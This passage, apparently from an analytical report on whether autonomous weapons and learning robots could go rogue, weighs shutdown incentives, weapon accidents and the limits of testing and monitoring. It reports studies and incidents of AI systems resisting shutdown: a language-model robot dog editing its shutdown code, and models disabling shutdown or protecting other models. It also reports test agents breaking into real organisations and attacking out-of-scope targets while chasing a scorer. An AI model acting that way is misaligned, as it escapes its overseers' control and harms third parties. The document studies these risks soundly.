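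Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a mathematical version of this idea in 2021. Suppose a machine can either be switched off or stay on and then choose among three other outcomes. If we assign rewards to the four outcomes at random, being switched off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so staying on is the best policy the other three quarters of the time. That share grows if the machine has more outcomes to choose from when it stays on. But the theorem is about policies that are the best possible for their reward, and training seldom finds those. Engineers also don't choose rewards at random. They can deliberately give shutdown a high reward, or build a machine that has no influence over whether it is switched off.

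Critics also object that the argument assumes long-range planning. For a machine that expects 1 point at every future step, V is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. V is 99 if γ is 0.99 and 0 if γ is 0. A machine trained only for its next reward therefore loses no reward by being switched off afterwards. A missile seeker that only has to keep a target in the centre of its image for a few seconds is close to this case.

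Narrow weapon software may also have no way to represent being switched off. An automatic warship gun calculates where an incoming missile will be. If its inputs include nothing about the sailor at the console and its outputs only aim and fire the gun, its software cannot connect the sailor with a future loss of points.

This objection is strong for the weapons now in service that work by fixed rules. It is weaker for a machine that learns by trial and error in a simulation where someone can stop it. Such a machine needs no concept of shutdown to find that certain actions lead to higher scores. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment could have "learned" to attack the communication tower in this way. The objection is weakest for a robot controlled by a language model, because the text used to train such models contains a lot about machines, switches and orders.

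### The off-switch game

Whether a machine allows itself to be switched off can also depend on how sure it is of what people want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's payoff is 0 if it is switched off. Otherwise it is the value of the act to the human, which the robot may be unsure of.

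Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human permits the good act and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone and deferring to the human, because it is uncertain and the human has information it lacks.

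A robot that is certain the act is worth +10 has no such incentive. If the human wrongly stops good acts 5% of the time, acting at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the robot does better by ignoring the human. If the robot instead puts the probability that the act is good at q, and the human still stops every bad act, deferring saves 50(1 − q) on average and loses 0.5q through wrongful stops. The two are equal when q is about 0.99, so with these stakes even a robot that is 98% sure the act is good should defer.

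The game suggests building machines that treat their instructions as evidence about what people want, but it doesn't describe how machines are ordinarily built. The invented interceptor has no relevant uncertainty, because its reward is the number of hits its sensor records, and a human who stops it from chasing decoys only lowers that number. The result also requires a human who judges well and a robot that estimates its own uncertainty accurately, since a robot that is 99.9% sure and wrong will override the person who could have corrected it.

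### Tests of shutdown resistance

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes the most direct test on a robot. A language model controlled a robot dog through a camera and movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes took steps to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made it less common, but did not eliminate it in simulation.

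Ten physical trials are too few to give a precise rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%, but they show that the behaviour can occur outside a purely virtual test. The model could only do this because the researchers had left the shutdown code where it could access it. It would not have had the same opportunity with a switch that cuts the battery's power.

Palisade had earlier reported similar behaviour in software, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to explain it. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model works through a series of maths problems and then learns that asking for the next one will shut it down before it can submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, 1,000 times under each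 set of instructions:

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Models from OpenAI also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under the clearest instructions, and all the models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and had tried to complete what looked like the main task. The low figure of 7% also overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted a model as failing to comply even if it only tried to submit its answers early. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, the model's written reasoning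 included the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

A critic in the discussion below the post objected to this explanation, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is following exactly the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described, and that clear instructions merely outweigh that reasoning for now. One of the investigators answered that the test shows, at most, reasoning about one task, and gives no evidence of a general tendency. Both readings fit the data. The investigator is right that nothing here requires a lasting drive for self-preservation, but a commander whose drone ignores a recall order to finish its mission has much the same problem either way. Clear instructions also did not fully prevent the behaviour, since 16% of runs failed the strict test even after the model had been told to comply, and Palisade's own clearer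 instructions only reduced the behaviour.

Later results complicate the explanation that confused instructions cause this behaviour. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers in California on seven models, each given a job that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven sometimes protected the other model, although nothing in the prompts stressed finishing a task. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, but in only 1% when it was alone. The researchers could not explain why, and suggested that the models might be playing a role or copying patterns from their training text. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026, which found that scheming to avoid shutdown fell almost to nothing once prompts no longer stressed the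 goal.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates two other studies of self-preservation as weakly positive. One tested 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing their goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler behaviour that the scenarios provoke.

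The tests support a fairly narrow worry about weapons. A language model that controls a robot will sometimes interfere with its own shutdown mechanism if it can reach the mechanism and has an unfinished task. How often it does so depends greatly on the wording of its instructions. None of the tests involved a weapon or the kind of narrow guidance software that most autonomous weapons use.

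## What has gone wrong with machines in use

Weapons that act on their own have killed people by mistake, but there is no well-documented case of one acquiring its own objective or resisting being switched off. Fixed rules and broken parts caused the deadliest accidents whose causes are known, and learning had no documented role in them. In 2026, software agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which is the closest real match to the stronger form of the claim that self-learning robots could go rogue.

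| Case | Harm | Sense of "going rogue" | Part played by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles, Iraq war, 2003 | 3 friendly aircrew killed | Malfunction | None documented |
| Anti-aircraft gun, South Africa, 2007 | 9 soldiers killed, 15 injured | Malfunction | None |
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | 1 pedestrian killed | Malfunction | Probable, in recognising objects |
| Kargu-2 drones, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | None shown | Possible, before launch |
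| Test of attack drones, Ukraine, about 2024 | 2 soldiers reportedly killed | None shown | Probable, before launch |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | A collision and a capsized boat | Malfunction, with human error | None documented |
| AI agents under test, 2026 | Break-ins at real organisations | Unwanted pursuit of a given objective | Central |

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and launches missiles at threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The second, in April, was a US Navy F/A-18 with one pilot.

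The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how several failures combined. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and by whether they answered an electronic challenge called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were based on the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The aircraft's IFF didn't answer, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

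The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also named the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. "Autonomous" here doesn't mean that the computer acted alone. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

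People made the same mistake about the F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. But it found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic". Misidentification was not limited to the Patriot computer, since the Board also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

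The Patriot shootdowns were unintended engagements caused by a malfunction, in the broad sense that includes misclassification as well as broken parts. They partly resemble failures caused by a badly chosen reward, because the programmed criteria didn't capture what the programmers wanted to detect. But Patriot was applying criteria that people had written, not searching for ways to raise a score, and no inquiry mentions a learned policy.

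The designers had also had some warning. John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown the system could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training didn't cover it.

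Hawley puts the rate of friendly fire at 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. Measured against the roughly 41,000 coalition flights that the Defense Science Board counted, the rate is about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them matters for any weapon that classifies its own targets. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very accurate classifier could have raised many of its alarms over friends. Suppose that it detects all nine enemy missiles and wrongly flags just one friendly flight in 10,000. It would then raise about 4.1 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would be

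9 / (9 + 4.1) ≈ 0.69

Nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The same arithmetic applies to a recognition system trained on data, which can score highly in testing and still pick out a high proportion of wrong targets if real targets are rare.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a burst from an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35mm model, was one of eight in a line, 20 metres apart. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported the defence minister's account to parliament that technicians had just finished repairing the gun, and that it was the first day of live ammunition for the soldiers in the exercise.

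Nobody nearby had time to intervene, though accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. The Mail & Guardian puts it at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, writes that the gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds.

The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the part connecting a selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. The board examined the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten.

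The police investigation agreed that neither software nor negligence was responsible. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which should have kept it from turning outside a set arc, seemed to have been missing. End-stops are a physical safeguard against this kind of mechanical failure, so his objection doesn't suggest a software fault.

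The Lohatla accident was a simple malfunction, so it is weak evidence about machines that learn. It does show that many machines can share a fault without software being the cause, since about a fifth of the army's guns had the same broken part. It also shows why a stop button may be no use, because a gun that turns and fires within seconds can kill people before anyone reaches the controls.

### What the United Nations found in Libya

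The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that can dive onto a target and explode. A few sentences in a United Nations report (2021) made it famous as possibly the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. The report came from the Security Council's panel of experts on Libya, which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo during the civil war, in which Turkey supported the government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar.

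The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones or lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. A separate table lists the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey transferred to Libya in breach of the embargo.

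This is evidence that the drone was in Libya and that it could attack without a radio link. But the word "or" makes it unclear which weapon carried out any particular attack, and a description of how the drone was programmed doesn't establish that anyone used its autonomous mode. The panel attributed no deaths to the Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also noted that the report doesn't say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

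Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "significant casualties" in the next paragraph of the UN text. An article from the technology site The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, says that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties. In the UN text, the phrase refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to those forces. It describes lost equipment and does not indicate how many soldiers died or what killed them.

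Turkey's defence industry rejected the story. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack before the drone strikes, according to the EurAsian Times. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. Both men had an interest in denying it. Demir also based his argument on how the Turkish armed forces give orders, which doesn't show how their Libyan allies might have used the same drone.

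Even if the most dramatic version is true, the Kargu-2 didn't go rogue, because it was programmed to find and attack targets without a radio link. Its machine vision may well have used machine learning, but nobody has produced evidence that the drone learned after activation or chose targets its users didn't want.

### The Ukrainian "Terminator mode"

New Scientist reported a more specific claim. As Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) retells it, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist report to 10 June 2026 and this test to two years earlier.

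Further coverage in August was about the same test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary by researcher Gerald Mako, traces the claim to one man, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said the drones cut their communications after switching to "Terminator mode", searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input.

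The evidence that this happened is suggestive but thin. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry and may have had direct knowledge of the test, but he also has a commercial interest in what Ukrainian drones can do. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it, but it officially prohibits using AI for the final stage of an attack, so it has a reason to keep quiet whether or not the story is true. The drones couldn't have sent back video of the strikes because their communications were cut. Tom's Hardware reports that people inferred the deaths from a later reconnaissance flight by a piloted drone, which is better evidence that people died than of what killed them.

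According to Small Wars Journal, the test was also a one-off. This fits the assessment in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a survey of Russian and Ukrainian drone programmes for the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. But such tests may become more common. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian officials were discussing relaxing the rules with defence companies.

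If the account is accurate, these drones were autonomous weapons under both the American and the UN definitions, and they did what their operators sent them to do. The danger came from the order to attack everything in an area, because a drone that does so can't distinguish a soldier from a medic or a farmer. If it had killed a farmer, nobody could have blamed a hidden objective. The strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station is similarly hard to blame on one, because human operators had sent the drone there.

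### Drone boats that didn't obey

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents while testing boats that can steer themselves. Neither involved the use of a weapon. In the first, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

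The second accident happened in July during a test off California that was meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. A boat made by Saronic stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a boat made by its rival BlackSea hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the accident.

No official finding on the cause of either accident is public. One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Maritime Executive reports that a person had sent the towed boat "an inadvertent command" before it accelerated, so the boat may have been responding to that command. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment.

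The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomy software. The pause suggests officials were worried about the software, but it doesn't establish that L3Harris was at fault. The company told Reuters it stood behind its product.

These accidents came closer to a loss of control than the Patriot shootdowns did, because for a few seconds the people nearby couldn't direct or stop a moving machine. But those people regained control, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a learned policy was involved or that a machine resisted commands. The fault was probably in the connections between systems from different makers. Such faults could become more common if a military buys boats from one company and their control software from another.

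### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide a much larger public record of how learned policies behave in the physical world. Their makers use trained networks to recognise vehicles and people and, increasingly, to predict what other road users will do. American companies must report many crashes to federal regulators, while armies have no comparable duty to disclose weapon accidents.

The largest peer-reviewed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers the taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran in four American cities up to January 2025. The taxis had an estimated 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

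These researchers work for Waymo, and comparisons with human drivers depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. The distance is also too short to draw firm conclusions about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. The difference in injuries is still large enough to be good evidence that a learned policy can operate among the public for long periods without often doing something dangerous that its makers didn't intend.

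The best-known failure involved a less mature system, a self-driving test car belonging to the taxi company Uber, which killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was about to cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms.

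The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. In the five-part scheme this was a malfunction. Learning probably played some part, because engineers normally train this kind of object recognition on examples. But the deliberate delay and the rule that discarded the earlier positions were design decisions. The car wasn't pursuing an unwanted objective, and nobody reported that it resisted the driver.

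Waymo's results don't transfer directly to weapons. Its taxis drive in cities the company has mapped, among road users who mostly want to avoid a collision. An enemy will jam a weapon's sensors, disguise targets and release decoys. A car company can also study millions of ordinary journeys before it expands to a new city, but an army may first use a weapon in conditions that no test included.

### Software agents that broke into real systems

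The strongest real evidence for the first premise comes from computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*).

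METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Understanding the scorer could help them do well on the test, so it looks as if they carried out the attack in pursuit of the objective they had been given, in a way nobody wanted. The finding gives little support to the idea that they wanted freedom or had turned against OpenAI. However, inferring a motive from an agent's messages and actions is uncertain, and the break-in at Hugging Face was real whatever the motive.

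Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed later that month that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had misconfigured the tests. The people who set up the tests were therefore partly to blame, since a properly isolated test wouldn't have given the models a route to anyone else's computers. But the breaches also happened because the models used that route.

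A model can exceed its task even when no real system is exposed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Because some safeguards were off, these rates don't show how often the released product would behave this way, but they suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily keep more closely to its task.

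Some of this could also happen with robots. A robot that takes its instructions through a language model uses the same kind of technology as the agents, and the robot dog in the Palisade tests interfered with its own shutdown by changing code it could reach. If engineers give such a robot an objective, network access and the ability to write software, it could exceed its authorisation the same way the agents did. Robots that share messages might also coordinate in ways their operators hadn't planned.

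Most autonomous weapons have none of these abilities. A missile seeker cannot write code or post messages, and a small drone's battery limits how far it can go. The agents were also taking hacking tests, so developers had given them the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses in computer systems. The more immediate danger for an army may lie in the networks around its weapons. An agent that plans missions or manages a drone fleet from a computer could send a harmful order to machines that are working as designed.

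### What secrecy leaves out

The known cases are a skewed sample. The Patriot shootdowns led to detailed inquiries, but they killed British and American aircrew, whose governments had to explain the deaths. An army has much less reason to investigate when its weapon kills an enemy soldier or a civilian in territory it doesn't control. Even in the Patriot cases, the Defense Science Board's full report remains classified.

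Mako points out that an autonomous weapon with no data link may leave no operator's log or video, so investigators can't easily establish who or what chose the target. A commander could then blame the software for a strike he had ordered, or a government could claim that a person had approved a decision that software made alone. Public incidents also can't provide an accident rate, because armies rarely publish how often they use a weapon without incident.

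The record is weakest on machines that keep learning after activation. None of these accounts establishes that a robot or weapon changed its own weights during use and then caused harm. We would expect that if such machines were rare or absent, however dangerous they might be, so it is poor evidence that they would be safe. The Patriot and Lohatla cases show how weapons with fixed rules can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often a fielded weapon would fail if its policy kept changing.

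## Whether testing and supervision would catch a failure

Testing can expose faults that appear often, and a supervisor can stop a weapon that acts slowly enough. Neither reliably catches a rare fault, especially one an enemy can trigger on purpose. The second premise, that testing and supervision will miss some unintended behaviour, is therefore well supported for learned policies, though engineers can limit the damage from missed faults. It is less clear whether the people these weapons would replace make fewer mistakes.

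### Why nobody can simply read the policy

When a weapon follows written rules, investigators can find the rule that went wrong. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could establish that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because someone had written them down. A neural network has millions of weights, and no single weight represents "launcher" or "bus".

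The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled weapons under realistic conditions, describes systems that "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data". It also warns that training on the same data twice can produce two different models. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and exclude reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. Weapons that use those techniques must still be tested under other Pentagon rules.

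Testers therefore have to run the machine and watch what it does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions a system might meet could easily number in the billions to trillions. With a conventional weapon, testers can often use physics to predict what happens between two tested conditions. The guidebook notes that a learned component may have no underlying model that allows such predictions, so good results at noon and at midnight don't guarantee a good result at dusk.

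### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a weapon fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10,000 sorties at that rate |
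|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

An army that has flown 300 tests without a failure still can't rule out 100 failures in its next 10,000 sorties. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, which would take 41 years at 20 a day. In both cases the true rate may be far below the upper limit, but the tests can't show that it is.

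If a weapon fails once in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%. Testers then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have a new version to test.

The same arithmetic applies to cars and ordinary software. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that driverless cars would need millions and perhaps billions of test miles to demonstrate their safety. Showing with 95% confidence that they match the American road death rate would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a program would need about three billion runs without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

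The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions in which people will use the machine. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) states both assumptions in its version of the result, and weapon tests easily violate them. Suppose an army flies its 300 tests in ten batches of 30, each with the same weather and the same script. If failure depends only on the weather and the script, the army has run only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence is "only approximate, at best" for software that makes one driving decision after another.

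Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. A drone that never fires will never hit a civilian, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only unlawful strikes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting a run as a failure if the machine misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. But a single total can hide the failures that matter most. Salako and Muhammad found that records which don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. For a weapon, such a record would show one error but not whether the weapon had ignored a tank or attacked a bus.

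### The enemy chooses the conditions

Tests cannot reproduce all the conditions of a war. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a United Nations research report in which Arthur Holland Michel argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and check a machine. In a 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Testers who see such a mistake can warn soldiers about it, but soldiers have no reason to look for a mistake that never appeared in testing.

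Armies also use weapons in ways that their designers didn't plan. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A crew can judge whether a new tactic is working as they try it. But a learned policy's test record is a much weaker guide to what it will do on a mission unlike any in its tests.

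Enemies make the problem worse because they don't choose situations at random. Suppose a pattern of tape makes a weapon mistake a bus for a launcher, and the pattern occurs naturally in one scene in 100,000. Three hundred random trials would have a 99.7% chance of missing the fault. But anyone who discovers it can put the tape on as many buses as he likes, and the weapon will mistake nearly all of them for launchers. Popular Science describes a milder case, in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign and a self-driving Tesla accelerated to 85 mph.

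Strong average performance doesn't protect against this. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well, by luring KataGo into blunders that normal opponents never provoked. An army can hire its own attackers to search for such faults before the enemy does. This finds more faults than random trials do, but if the attackers find none, the army still doesn't know how often the weapon will fail.

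### Every update needs new evidence

Each time developers change the weights, the old test record describes a policy that the weapon no longer uses. If an army updated its drones every week and wanted to keep the limit at 1%, it would need 300 trials without a failure each week, or 15,600 a year. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods that use some of the old evidence to support a claim about the new version, but these methods require good grounds for believing that the change was an improvement. That belief can be risky, since the robot arm in *CriticHack* opened the wrong drawer more often even as its success rate rose.

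Systems that keep learning after activation are even harder to test, and the Department of Defense guidebook describes their test results as only a snapshot. In its example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might then avoid passable brown ground elsewhere. The guidebook adds that such learning is not yet widespread, and that a force that refuses to use it could be left with machines whose predictable behaviour an enemy can exploit.

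### Ways to need fewer trials

Engineers can reasonably reply that they can simulate most of the 300,000 missions instead of flying them, prove some properties mathematically, and install a separate monitor that stops dangerous actions.

Simulation makes it practical to run the number of trials needed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends combining statistical tests with generated simulations, because correctly labelled real test data take so long to collect. GS and colleagues use simulation to map the conditions under which a policy stays reliable. They add increasing amounts of noise to what the machine senses and does, run many independent trials at each level, and certify only the levels where the upper limit on the failure rate is low enough. Their method doesn't require access to the policy's weights, so a government could use it on a product whose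 maker keeps the weights secret.

However, the certificate only covers the simulated world. If the simulator never produces a tree that looks like a person, even a million runs won't show whether the robot would mistake such a tree for a person. More runs reduce the uncertainty from chance but don't correct errors in the simulator, so testers have to check its predictions against real trials.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system obeys a stated rule in every case the proof covers. *SafeAdapt* gave that kind of guarantee, but only in small grid games. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* shows how to combine proofs and trials on a larger system. It divides a machine into parts, each with a contract, which is a guarantee that holds as long as the other parts meet theirs. A reference controller written to one of these contracts met its requirements in all 30 trials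 on the live system. By the formula above, 30 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so much of the assurance has to come from the proof.

Such proofs rest on assumptions about perception. In the same framework, a guarantee that the machine will keep clear of people depends on another guarantee about how accurately it senses them. An engineer may be able to prove that a drone never attacks anything it has classified as a bus, but the proof doesn't protect a bus that the drone has classified as a launcher. Nobody has a formula for "combatant" or "civilian" that a proof could use.

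Run-time monitors may be the most useful of the three. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement for driverless cars in which one channel computes an action, a second checks it, and a third carries out a safe fallback if the check fails. A weapon's monitor could block any attack outside a set area or after a set time. Engineers can write those rules by hand and check them line by line, even if the policy itself is opaque.

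A monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error in at most 1 sortie in 100, and the monitor misses at most 1 error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through at most once in 100,000 sorties. Testers could support those two figures with about 300 trials of the policy and 3,000 staged errors for the monitor, instead of 300,000 trials of the whole system, though with slightly less confidence. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the policy and shares its blind spots, it might miss half the errors, and one could get through as often as once every 200 sorties.

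Testing and supervision work best for limits that engineers can state exactly, such as area, time and speed. They work least well for recognising people and objects, where a learned policy is most likely to behave in ways its makers did not expect. Both can miss an objective the robot has learned if the behaviour it causes stays within the stated limits.

### Three ways to supervise a weapon

If testing misses a fault, a person may still prevent the harm. How likely that is depends on what the weapon does if the person does nothing. Some weapons attack only after an operator approves each engagement. Others attack unless an operator vetoes the attack. Still others give the operator no role after activation, so the last human decision is to launch the weapon with a given target profile, area and time limit.

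Two ordinary problems show the difference. In one, the enemy jams the radio link. In the other, one operator supervises 20 drones that each ask for a decision once a minute, which leaves three seconds per decision. If a proper look takes ten seconds, the operator can examine only six of the 20 requests each minute.

| The person's role | If the enemy jams the link | If 20 drones each ask once a minute |
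|---|---|---|
| Approves each engagement | No attack | 14 requests wait, unless the operator approves them without looking |
| Can veto | The attack goes ahead, unless the weapon's makers have told it to hold fire | 14 attacks go ahead without a proper look |
| Only activates the weapon | No change | The drones do not ask |

Requiring approval is the safest arrangement in both cases, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming it, which gives armies a reason to let drones finish an attack alone. An army could instead make its weapons hold fire when they lose contact, or hire more operators. Giving each decision 30 seconds would take ten operators instead of one.

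### Two standards of human control

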